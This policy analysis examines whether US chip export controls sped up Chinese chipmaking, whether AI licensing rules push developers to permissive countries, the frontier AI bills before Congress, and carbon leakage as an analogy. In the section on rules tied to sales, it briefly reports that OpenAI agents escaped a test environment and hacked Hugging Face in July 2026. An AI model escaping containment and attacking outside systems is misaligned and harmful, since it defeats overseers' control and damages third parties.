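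Rhodium Group also considers a more lenient policy, under which Chinese companies would rent computing power through large American cloud providers. The American advantage would then fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. Some of this work could move to the United States, where Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to control remote access to advanced chips, had passed the House by May, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but had not become law by early December. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies have preferred other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States.

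## Whether chip controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking

Export controls have left Chinese AI companies short of compute, and critics of the controls expect Chinese chipmakers to take the opportunity to supply it. If they do, the United States will have slowed its rival for a few years but created a Chinese industry that it can no longer cut off.

China was working to replace imported AI chips and chipmaking machines with domestic ones, a process called indigenization, long before the controls. The growth of Chinese chipmakers therefore does not by itself show that the controls backfired. The test is how much faster the chipmakers grew than they would have without the controls.

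### How losing foreign chips can help domestic makers

For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. A chipmaker with few customers earns little money for research and learns little about how its chips behave in everyday use, so its next chip is likely to be behind too. Companies that build chipmaking machines have the same difficulty, since they need to run their machines on a working production line to find out what goes wrong.

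Export controls can speed up Chinese chipmaking by making foreign supply unreliable. A Chinese company that worries about losing access to Nvidia's chips has a reason to order some from Huawei, even if they are slower. Those orders pay for research, and working with a demanding customer helps Huawei's engineers improve the next generation of chips.

The fear of controls can be enough to make Chinese chipmakers start replacing American technology. Gregory Allen's CSIS report *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes Chinese leaders' reaction when Washington cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American chips in April 2018. The following year, the memory chipmaker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its production, although no significant American control applied to it at the time. More than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign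 full-time.

There is also statistical evidence that customers switch to Chinese suppliers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* that after Washington put Chinese companies on its export control lists, those companies replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones. American suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, apparently because they feared these customers would pass the goods on. A control aimed at one company can therefore lead several others to look for domestic suppliers.

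Chinese chipmakers buy machines and parts from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and some Chinese companies design chips that only foreign factories can make well. The United States restricts access to this equipment and these factories, as well as to chips. Controls on chips increase demand for Chinese chips, while controls on equipment and factories limit how many chips China can make and how good they are. Whether the controls help or hurt Chinese chipmaking depends on which effect is larger, which can change over time.

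### Signs of faster growth

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the increase in demand for Chinese equipment has had the larger effect. Before the controls tightened, Chinese companies supplied about 10% to 15% of the chipmaking equipment China bought. Their share was 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. It reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, which carve and coat the surface of a chip.

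AI chips show a similar trend. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. At least nine Chinese AI chipmakers have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips each, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 units of a chip said to be comparable to Nvidia's H20. Chinese AI developers are also adapting their software to domestic chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek is the kind of demanding customer that Chinese chipmakers used to lack, although serving users is a different task from training a frontier model.

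Market shares can exaggerate progress, because a company's share also rises when its competitors sell less. If Chinese companies sell 100,000 AI chips in a year and foreign companies sell 300,000, the Chinese share is 25%. If controls then cut foreign sales to 100,000, the Chinese share rises to 50% even though Chinese sales haven't changed. The share also depends on whether the market includes compute rented abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chips supplied half of the compute located in China in early 2026, but only a third of the compute Chinese companies used, because those companies rented so much abroad.

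This objection applies less to equipment, where Chinese toolmakers have probably grown a great deal. If their sales had stayed flat, foreign sales would have had to fall by 38% in a single year to lift the Chinese share from 25% to 35%. Such a fall seems unlikely, since CSIS also reports that many American toolmakers were still increasing their sales to China in 2025. It adds that they would have sold even more if Chinese factories had not been redesigning their production to avoid American machines.

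However, Shivakumar and colleagues think Chinese toolmakers' gains probably come from older processes. Chipmakers describe processes by a size in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers meaning more advanced chips. They cite the toolmaker Naura, which reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces used in 28 nm production at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. A factory with such equipment can make chips for many ordinary products but not competitive AI chips.

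For the same reason, it is doubtful whether China has met its own equipment target. Shivakumar and colleagues write that the 35% share exceeded a government target of 30% for 2025. But in the 2015 plan that Allen quotes, the 30% target applies to equipment for 20 to 14 nm processes, which is harder to make. The 35% share covers all equipment and comes mainly from older machines, so it does not show that toolmakers met that target.

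### Beijing and the H200

Washington's 2026 offer to loosen its controls is a rough test of whether access to American chips would restore China's dependence on them. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others hope it would, and argue that tighter controls speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. This would work only if Beijing let Chinese companies buy the chips.

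When Washington began approving sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", CSIS reports, and was said to be planning a cap on imports. Beijing relented somewhat in July. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number. Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why, and the combined total might be below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

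ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Washington had licensed up to about 100,000 chips for each company, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) reported that these were to remain in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. By late November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting there for Beijing's approval.

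The Chinese government was therefore willing to leave powerful chips unused during a severe shortage in order to protect its own chipmakers. This is strong evidence against the idea that selling China more chips would end its drive for self-reliance, but weaker evidence on whether the controls caused that drive. Beijing might have protected its chipmakers even without the controls, or it might have learned from ZTE and the 2022 controls that it could not rely on American suppliers. In the second case, US approval of one more chip would not easily restore its trust in those suppliers.

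Chinese technology companies have been less eager than their government to replace Nvidia chips. After four years of controls and official pressure to buy Chinese, Tencent still planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (roughly $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one source in a Reuters report, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). It changed its plans only after Washington restricted rented compute in November. Tencent is now considering moving as much as half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers, including Huawei and Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money to Chinese chips, including their own designs.

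This is the clearest recent example of the mechanism that critics describe. Within weeks of a new restriction taking effect, three large buyers began to redirect money to Chinese chipmakers. Investors expect the chipmakers to benefit. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reported a surge in the shares of companies that supply the industry. The controls can still change what Chinese companies buy, even if they have little further effect on Beijing's goals.

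### What China would have done anyway

The effect of the controls can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without them. There are good reasons to think it would have grown quickly anyway.

In 2014 and 2015 the Chinese government began its largest effort to build up its chip industry. CSIS estimates that the effort has received about $150 billion in public money to date. The goal was for China to make 70% of the chips it used by the end of 2025. A 2006 plan had already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and the 2015 roadmap called for China to produce the most advanced type of lithography machine before 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the broad controls began.

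China reached only about 30%, far short of the 70% target. Both sides can cite this shortfall. Shivakumar and colleagues say it shows that money was not enough and that Chinese chipmakers also needed willing customers, which the controls then gave them. But 2025 was also the third full year of broad controls, and if they had transformed the whole industry, one might expect a result closer to the target.

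Allen compares chipmaking with solar panels and electric cars, which China came to dominate without American export controls. The United States did not restrict exports of the machines for making silicon solar cells, and China now leads in both the cells and the machines. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and worked closely with local suppliers, which now provide over 95% of its parts and also supply its competitors. Foreign companies can strengthen a future rival by selling to it and training its workers.

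Until October 2022, foreign toolmakers taught Chinese factories to get the most out of their machines, and industry sources told CSIS that some also did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. The controls ended much of this help, which complicates the claim that they sped up Chinese chipmaking. Chinese toolmakers gained customers who had become afraid to rely on foreign suppliers, but lost American parts and advice.

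Allen cites a 2024 analysis by Bernstein Research in which the difficulty of the technology predicted China's progress better than the strictness of the controls did. If the controls were the main cause of that progress, we would expect it to be fastest where they were strictest. The later growth in equipment for mature processes also fits Bernstein's finding, because foreign companies could still sell China many of those machines. Fear of future controls may have contributed to this growth, but so did the fact that older machines are easier to copy.

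Allen also collected the research spending of the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers. It grew very fast from 2015, and growth slowed somewhat after 2021 but remained high. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 controls simply having set off a boom. Perhaps the ZTE affair had already convinced everyone, and the industry could not absorb money any faster. Chinese factories may also have been stockpiling foreign machines before the rules tightened further, which left less money for domestic ones. The heads of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, said in July 2024 that they expected Chinese purchases to fall because customers were struggling to digest what they had bought.

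Allen's figures end in 2024 at the latest, before the domestic share rose from 25% to 35%. Bernstein had expected China to miss its goals for equipment. The new figures somewhat support Shivakumar and colleagues, but they do not separate the effect of the controls from that of ten years of subsidies, which may have been starting to produce results. Allen concluded that the controls clearly increased China's desire for domestic equipment, but that this did not necessarily mean faster progress.

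### Limits on what Chinese factories can make

A surge in orders helps a chipmaker only if a factory can fill them. The main bottleneck is lithography, in which a machine projects light onto a silicon wafer to print a circuit pattern. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. Factories with older machines can print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

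SMIC has never had an EUV machine from ASML, because the Dutch government cancelled the export license in 2019 at Washington's request. CSIS reports that equipment controls have in the near term effectively kept China from producing chips more advanced than 7 nm, which is several generations behind TSMC's best. A team of former ASML engineers has reportedly built an EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from ASML's older models. If the report is right, this is a serious achievement, and the ban gave China an urgent reason to attempt it, though China had planned to build its own machine before the ban. But one laboratory machine is still far from a fleet that can run in factories day and night.

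The November 2026 rule also tightened limits on Chinese companies' use of foreign chip factories. Many of these companies design AI chips but rely on TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea to make them. According to AsiaOne, TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and is steering those designers toward 28 nm and 40 nm processes. They now have to compete with Huawei for capacity at Chinese factories, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has faced limits on expanding its output.

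The money that Tencent and others are moving may buy fewer additional chips than it seems. DeepSeek and other buyers already wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips, as Kok and colleagues reported. If production cannot rise, another 15 billion yuan from Tencent would mainly lengthen the queue or raise prices. Higher prices could pay for new factories, but those take years to build and need equipment that the US restricts. AsiaOne's sources also expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, so domestic chipmakers may get a larger share of a budget that is growing less than planned.

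Chip controls increase demand for Chinese-made chips, but equipment controls currently seem to offset much of that benefit to Chinese chipmakers by limiting the machines they can buy. A government that blocked chip sales but not equipment sales would get a much worse result, because Chinese chipmakers would gain customers and could buy the machines needed to supply them.

### Studies of Chinese companies under earlier controls

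Economists have tried to get around the missing comparison by studying Chinese companies affected by a control alongside similar ones that were not. The difference between the two groups afterward gives an estimate of the control's effect. These studies have reached opposite conclusions.

The best evidence that controls encourage innovation comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In 2006 the American government drafted a rule to restrict 77 categories of products that China's military might use. After reviewing public comments, it dropped 18 categories and restricted the other 59 in June 2007. The paper uses data up to 2013 to compare Chinese companies that had imported restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

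Companies in the first group cut their imports of the restricted products from the United States by 89.5% relative to the second group. Their imports of these products from all countries fell by 55.4%, so they did not make up the loss elsewhere. But their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. The patents covered many subjects besides the restricted products, which suggests the companies were looking for other ways of doing business as well as replacements.

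Chinese suppliers of the restricted products reacted in a more focused way. Their patent applications related to those products rose by 361%, but from a very low starting point. For every 100 suppliers, applications rose from about two a year to about nine.

The products that stayed on the list differed from those the government dropped, because officials considered how useful each product was to the military, how much of it America exported and whether other countries sold it. Companies that imported the listed products might therefore have developed differently from those that imported the dropped ones even without the controls. To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with companies matched on size, growth, research and patents. The rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The 49.1% figure for R&D spending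 is therefore less certain than the finding on patents.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that putting companies on the Entity List, which requires their suppliers to get an American license, reduced their patent applications by 9.9%. The study matched each company added between 2013 and 2019 with an unlisted company in the same sector that had a similar patent record. The reduction was 14.0% when patents that later inventors cited often were given more weight, so quality fell as well as quantity.

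The fall in patenting came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such partners did not patent less, and by some measures they patented more. Companies that already had many patents also suffered less. Listing a company seems to hurt it by cutting off knowledge as well as goods, so listing should become less effective as Chinese companies rely less on American expertise.

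*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) compared listed companies with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022. It found no increase in the listed companies' R&D spending, and their total assets fell. Companies under the stricter form of listing received more financial support from the Chinese government. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing reduced companies' revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but found no significant effect on their ability to pay their debts.

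Albertson and colleagues had enough data for only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies, and they required at least three years of data after listing. Companies that collapsed sooner are missing, which would make the damage look smaller than it was. But a listed company can also move business to a new affiliate that is not on the list, and the data would then show a loss of revenue that the owners had not suffered.

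### Why the results differ

Being on the Entity List is much harsher than losing access to a few products. Sales at the companies Liu and colleagues studied fell by only 3.4%, so those companies still had money for research. A company that loses more than half its revenue may want to invent substitutes but be unable to afford it.

The periods also differ. In 2007 China was further behind, so a company could progress by working out what foreigners already knew. It could also still hire foreign experts and buy most foreign equipment. Companies that the US listed after 2018 were often closer to the frontier, where the missing knowledge is harder to find.

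Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Albertson and colleagues cite several recent papers that found more innovation after listing, including higher R&D intensity, which is usually research spending as a share of revenue. This ratio can rise when a company is in trouble. If revenue falls by 58% and research spending stays the same, the ratio becomes 2.4 times as high.

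The findings are more consistent for the companies that supply the targets. Liu and colleagues found more patents among domestic suppliers of restricted products, and Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies turned to new Chinese suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in the fields whose technology the listed companies build on, but that other companies in the listed companies' own fields patented less. Controls can thus weaken the companies they target while helping the ones that replace American suppliers. For AI chips, Alibaba and Tencent resemble the importers that lose a product, and Huawei is one of the domestic suppliers that gain their business. But Huawei has also been on the Entity List since 2019, so it faces both effects.

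Averages can also be misleading because China's AI chip supply depends on a handful of companies, including Huawei. A control could shrink a hundred listed companies while one of that handful becomes a serious competitor to Nvidia. And if Beijing responds to controls by subsidizing the whole chip industry, listed and unlisted companies may both do more research. A comparison between them would then miss the shared increase, and could show no effect even if the national response was large.

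More patents do not necessarily lead to better AI chips, since a patent may cover only a small improvement to an old process. China's patent applications rose from fewer than 140,000 a year in the 1990s to nearly 1.6 million in 2022, according to Cao and colleagues, yet China still could not make an EUV machine for commercial use. Making chips takes hundreds of difficult steps, and one missing machine can disrupt the whole process. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the additional innovation they found led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

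The studies make it plausible that controls increase inventive effort in some Chinese companies, especially suppliers. But the studies do not show that the 2022 controls have brought China closer to making frontier chips than it would have been without them.

### Delay now and a stronger rival later

The immediate harm to China is easier to see. AsiaOne reports that Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot warned that losing overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Even the state-run Global Times conceded that frontier training faces challenges, while emphasizing China's prospects in affordable AI services (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

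Whether the delay is worth a stronger Chinese industry later depends partly on how fast that industry can grow. Rhodium Group estimated America's compute advantage in 2030 with slow and fast growth in Chinese chip production. It did this for two policy scenarios, a lenient one that allows rental through American cloud providers and one with strict enforcement.

| American policy | Advantage in 2027 | Advantage in 2030, slow Chinese growth | Advantage in 2030, fast Chinese growth |
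|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the policy has no effect on Chinese production, a strict policy leaves the United States further ahead in every case. Critics would reply that a strict policy causes the fast growth. Even if they are completely right, and a lenient policy leads to slow growth and a strict one to fast growth, the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and the strict policy gives the United States a larger advantage in 2027. The strict policy would leave the United States worse off by 2030 only if it made Chinese production grow even faster than in Rhodium Group's optimistic case.

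Controls could still leave China with more compute after 2030 than it would have had without them, if they make its chip industry grow faster. Suppose, for illustration, that controls halve China's compute today but raise its annual growth from 40% to 50%. China would need ten years to reach the level it would have had without controls. If growth rose to 60%, it would need about five.

People who agree about the state of Chinese chipmaking can still disagree about the controls, because they differ on when compute matters most. Anthropic and others who favor strict controls think AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that whoever builds such AI first could gain a decisive lead. On that view, a large advantage in 2027 justifies the controls even if they strengthen China's chip industry in the 2030s. Huang and others expect AI to develop more gradually, which makes the later years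 matter more.

A strong Chinese chip industry would also end Washington's influence over Chinese AI, even if China never caught up in compute. Washington can restrict rented compute that runs on American chips, but it could not restrict a Chinese data center that used Chinese chips made on Chinese machines. Any later limit on what that data center trained would require Beijing's consent.

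## Licensing rules and the move to permissive countries

Unlike chip controls, which hold back a rival's developers, license requirements and safety rules apply to developers under a government's own jurisdiction, who might respond by moving to more permissive countries. Belrose predicted that a pause would push developers abroad, and AI companies have given similar warnings about much milder rules.

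People who say that a rule drives AI abroad may mean that a developer moves its training or researchers to another country, withholds its product from the market with the rule, or threatens to do either. Only the first displaces development. Withholding a product deprives local users of it but leaves the research under the same managers and safeguards. A threat affects development only if lawmakers give in to it.

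### Cases from Europe and California

The best-known threat came in May 2023, when Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. OpenAI did its main research in San Francisco, so Altman was threatening to withhold a product. Within days he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich, and the Act became law in 2024.

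Companies have withheld products several times, mostly because of data protection law. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the Italian privacy regulator objected to its handling of personal data. Google had to answer questions from the Irish regulator before it released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after the American release. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would keep its models that process images out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta still trained those models and released them elsewhere, so withholding them from the EU did not slow their development.

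California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety protocols and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that it applied to any company doing business in California, wherever the company was based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

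None of these disputes ended with a frontier developer moving its training or research staff. The French company Mistral perhaps had the strongest reason to leave, since it was based in the EU. It lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models while the EU was negotiating the Act, but it stayed in Paris and announced a data center nearby in 2025.

AI companies sometimes move for other reasons. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore in 2025. Press reports linked the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI and on access to chips. Manus built its agents on other companies' models, so it had no large training operation to relocate.

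This record is weak evidence about licensing. Publishing a safety framework is a small burden for a frontier developer, whereas a license requirement could stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also rarely explain why they chose a country for a new data center, so a rule might redirect their growth without any company visibly leaving.

Developers can also respond to a rule by dropping the project, in which case the work moves elsewhere only if somebody else takes it up. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed why organizations abandon AI systems and found that the reasons included regulation and liability, as well as cost, technical problems and lack of demand. Their review covers AI systems of all kinds, however, and a frontier developer is unlikely to give up its main product.

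### What keeps developers in place

A frontier developer needs large quantities of chips, electricity, capital and specialized staff. A country that cannot supply these is of little use to a developer, even if it has no AI rules. In an October filing to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) similarly attributed America's ability to keep its lead to chips, data, talent and energy.

Chips also give the U.S. government leverage over developers that move to a permissive country. They would still want Nvidia's chips, and the government could require a license to export them there. It could also try to control the developers' models, as it did with its June 2026 order on Anthropic's newest models.

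The most direct warning about relocation from a frontier developer concerned electricity. In a March 2025 submission quoted by Abiri, Anthropic told the American government that a failure to meet AI's energy needs might force developers "to relocate overseas". A power shortage can make a training run impossible at home, while most safety rules only make it slower or more expensive. Slowing data center construction might therefore displace more work than requiring testing.

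A company can move a training run abroad without moving the people who design it, so the location of its staff does less to keep training in a country than it seems to. Chinese companies did this when they rented data centers in Southeast Asia. An American company could train in the Persian Gulf while its researchers stayed in California. But American courts would have jurisdiction over its managers and most of its property, so a rule that applied to the company instead of the data center would still bind it.

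### Rules that follow the sale

A rule that applies only where training happens is the easiest to avoid. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, under British copyright law for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that part of the case in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Regulators can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Research and testing before a model reaches the market are exempt. A developer therefore gains nothing under the Act by moving its training out of Europe, because its duties apply only once it puts the model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained.

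The developer can still give up the market, but this is expensive if the market is large. Suppose complying with a rule would cost a company 3% of its worldwide profit. The company does better to comply if the regulated market supplies 20% of that profit, but to leave if it supplies only 2%. This is one reason small countries have less freedom to regulate alone. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacks both the EU's "market-shaping power" and America's direct influence over the industry.

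Rules tied to sales have two serious gaps. The first is that companies with little business in a market have little to lose there. When the Italian privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The second is that people can still download open-weight models, as they could with DeepSeek's after the regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

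Sales rules may also take effect too late. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment, and the attack did not depend on any sale. If the greatest danger comes from models that companies use internally, a government has to regulate development as well as sales. Companies then have more reason to move abroad, unless the rules still apply to them after they move.

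### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act has the lightest requirements. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which set duties, including independent audits and incident reports, based on the developer's size. One sponsor said it focused on a handful of companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards.

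Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing bill, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If so, it would add less burden on American companies, and give them less reason to leave, than one might expect from a licensing bill.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes further than the other two. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. The regulator could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of these measures would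 take effect only after 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues do not discuss foreign models sold in the United States. Whether each bill covers these models would depend on how it defines a developer and a release, but some requirements are much easier to apply to foreign developers than others. A requirement to get approval before release could cover a Chinese chatbot offered to Americans as readily as an American one. If the Chinese company refused to seek approval, the government could bar it from selling the chatbot, though it would struggle to stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

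The SAFE AI Act's rules on internal work would be harder to apply abroad, because American evaluators could not work in DeepSeek's Hangzhou offices without Beijing's consent. Limits on the growth of capabilities would have the same problem. The Act would do more than the other bills about dangerous models before release, but it would also be the most uneven in constraining American companies more than Chinese ones. Its supporters therefore have to rely on the American lead or on an agreement with China.

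A separate dispute is whether federal law should override state AI laws. A June draft from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A September draft in the Senate would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer cannot easily avoid such laws by moving to Texas if it still does business in those states.

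### Carbon leakage as a comparison

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. If one country taxes carbon emissions, its factories may lose business to factories abroad that don't pay the tax. The carbon leakage rate is the resulting increase in foreign emissions divided by the reduction at home.

Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, combined 25 modeling studies of carbon leakage, the share of a country's emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere. The leakage rate was typically between 5% and 25%, averaging 14%, but the average fell to 6% when the country also charged for the carbon in its imports. Studies of actual outcomes have often found even less leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence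 of leakage from the EU's carbon market. However, this was a mild test because carbon prices were low for much of the period and the EU gave many factories free permits.

These averages cover whole economies. Models of individual industries such as steel and cement often give higher rates, because energy is a large part of those industries' costs.

Regulation could push AI training abroad more than it does cement or steel production. Cement is heavy and cheap, so shipping it a long way can cost more than the carbon tax saved by making it abroad. A company can control a training run from a distance, and the trained model can serve customers on another continent almost as easily as local ones. But frontier developers depend on a few chip companies that the United States and its allies can regulate, while a steelmaker can buy ore and furnaces from many countries.

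In the climate models, leakage also happens through prices. When a country burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more. Similarly, if American developers had to train less and bought fewer chips, Nvidia could sell those chips to someone else. Chips are so scarce in 2026 that it would sell nearly all of them. Export controls would keep many out of China, and the buyers might use most of the rest to serve customers instead of training frontier models. Without the controls, this kind of leakage could be large.

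At a leakage rate of 14%, the displaced work would have to be about seven times as dangerous as the work it replaced to cancel the benefit. AI's rate could easily be higher, and the calculation leaves out the risk that a rival finishes first. The climate models are more useful as a guide to designing rules. In them, charging for the carbon in imports removes more than half of the leakage, and the AI equivalent is applying a safety rule to every model sold in a country, including those developed abroad.

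### OpenAI's warning and Abiri's reply

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for protection from state AI laws. In the company's submission, Lehane (2025) warned that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" created by those laws, because they are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies". Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year.

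Abiri treats this as a warning that development will move to places with little oversight, but in that passage of his submission Lehane describes a handicap that would help Chinese companies catch up while American ones stayed at home. He does not mention anyone moving. OpenAI came closer to a claim about relocation in its April 2025 response to a British consultation on copyright, which Abiri also quotes. The company wrote that developers choose where to train based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance. That is plausible for copyright, as the Getty case shows, but less so for a safety rule tied to sales.

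OpenAI was right that state laws are harder to enforce against Chinese companies. DeepSeek's answer to the Italian regulator is an example. Whether this matters depends on how much the laws slow American developers, and Abiri argues that good regulation need not slow them at all. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. Companies that say they may leave may also have reasons other than regulation. In one survey Abiri cites, 43% of British founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the survey's report emphasized shortages of capital and specialized staff.

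Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision got permission to sell them 40% faster than under the usual process. The median time for an American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both cases show that well-run regulation can be faster than badly run regulation, but neither compares it with no regulation. Abiri also presents a survey as early evidence about AI rules, but the investors surveyed said that clear regulation would help the market for digital assets. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be costly, citing the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

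Abiri's argument works well for the state laws OpenAI complained about, which mainly require developers to document and report what they do. But it does not support a pause or a cap on research compute, because those measures are meant to slow development.

### Governments that compete for developers

Governments can weaken rules because they fear that developers will move, even if none ever does. The leakage rate cannot measure this separate kind of failure. If a government drops a rule before it takes effect, the rule has stopped no work that could move elsewhere.

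The most prominent case is the EU's decision in 2026 to delay parts of its AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported in July that an amendment had postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

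Competition was part of the reason. The European Commission presented the amendment as a way to make European companies more competitive, and the American government had been pressing Europe to regulate less. Abiri quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. But the Commission also had a practical reason, since the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, so Europe was not simply deregulating.

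The postponement is also weak evidence about frontier safety. The postponed high-risk duties concern how organizations use AI in sensitive settings. The duties on companies that make general-purpose models, including frontier developers, had already begun to apply in August 2025. If the EU had mainly feared losing frontier developers, it would probably have postponed those duties instead.

Britain is a clearer example of the fear of losing investment. Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier development but had not yet done so. Abiri attributes the delay partly to worries that strict rules would scare off investors.

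China has also loosened its rules, but they remain substantial. According to Abiri, regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI, apparently to help Chinese companies compete. They kept mandatory security assessments for public services, and Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while it waited for one. A developer that moved to China to avoid American licensing would still need government permission to launch a chatbot.

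## Withheld models and the turn to open-weight substitutes

A government or company can also restrict a model that already exists. The training is already done, so the restriction can't drive it abroad. But people who wanted to use the model may turn to another, and the worry is that they will choose an open-weight one. A company that hosts its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights, because anyone can keep a copy and no one can recall it.

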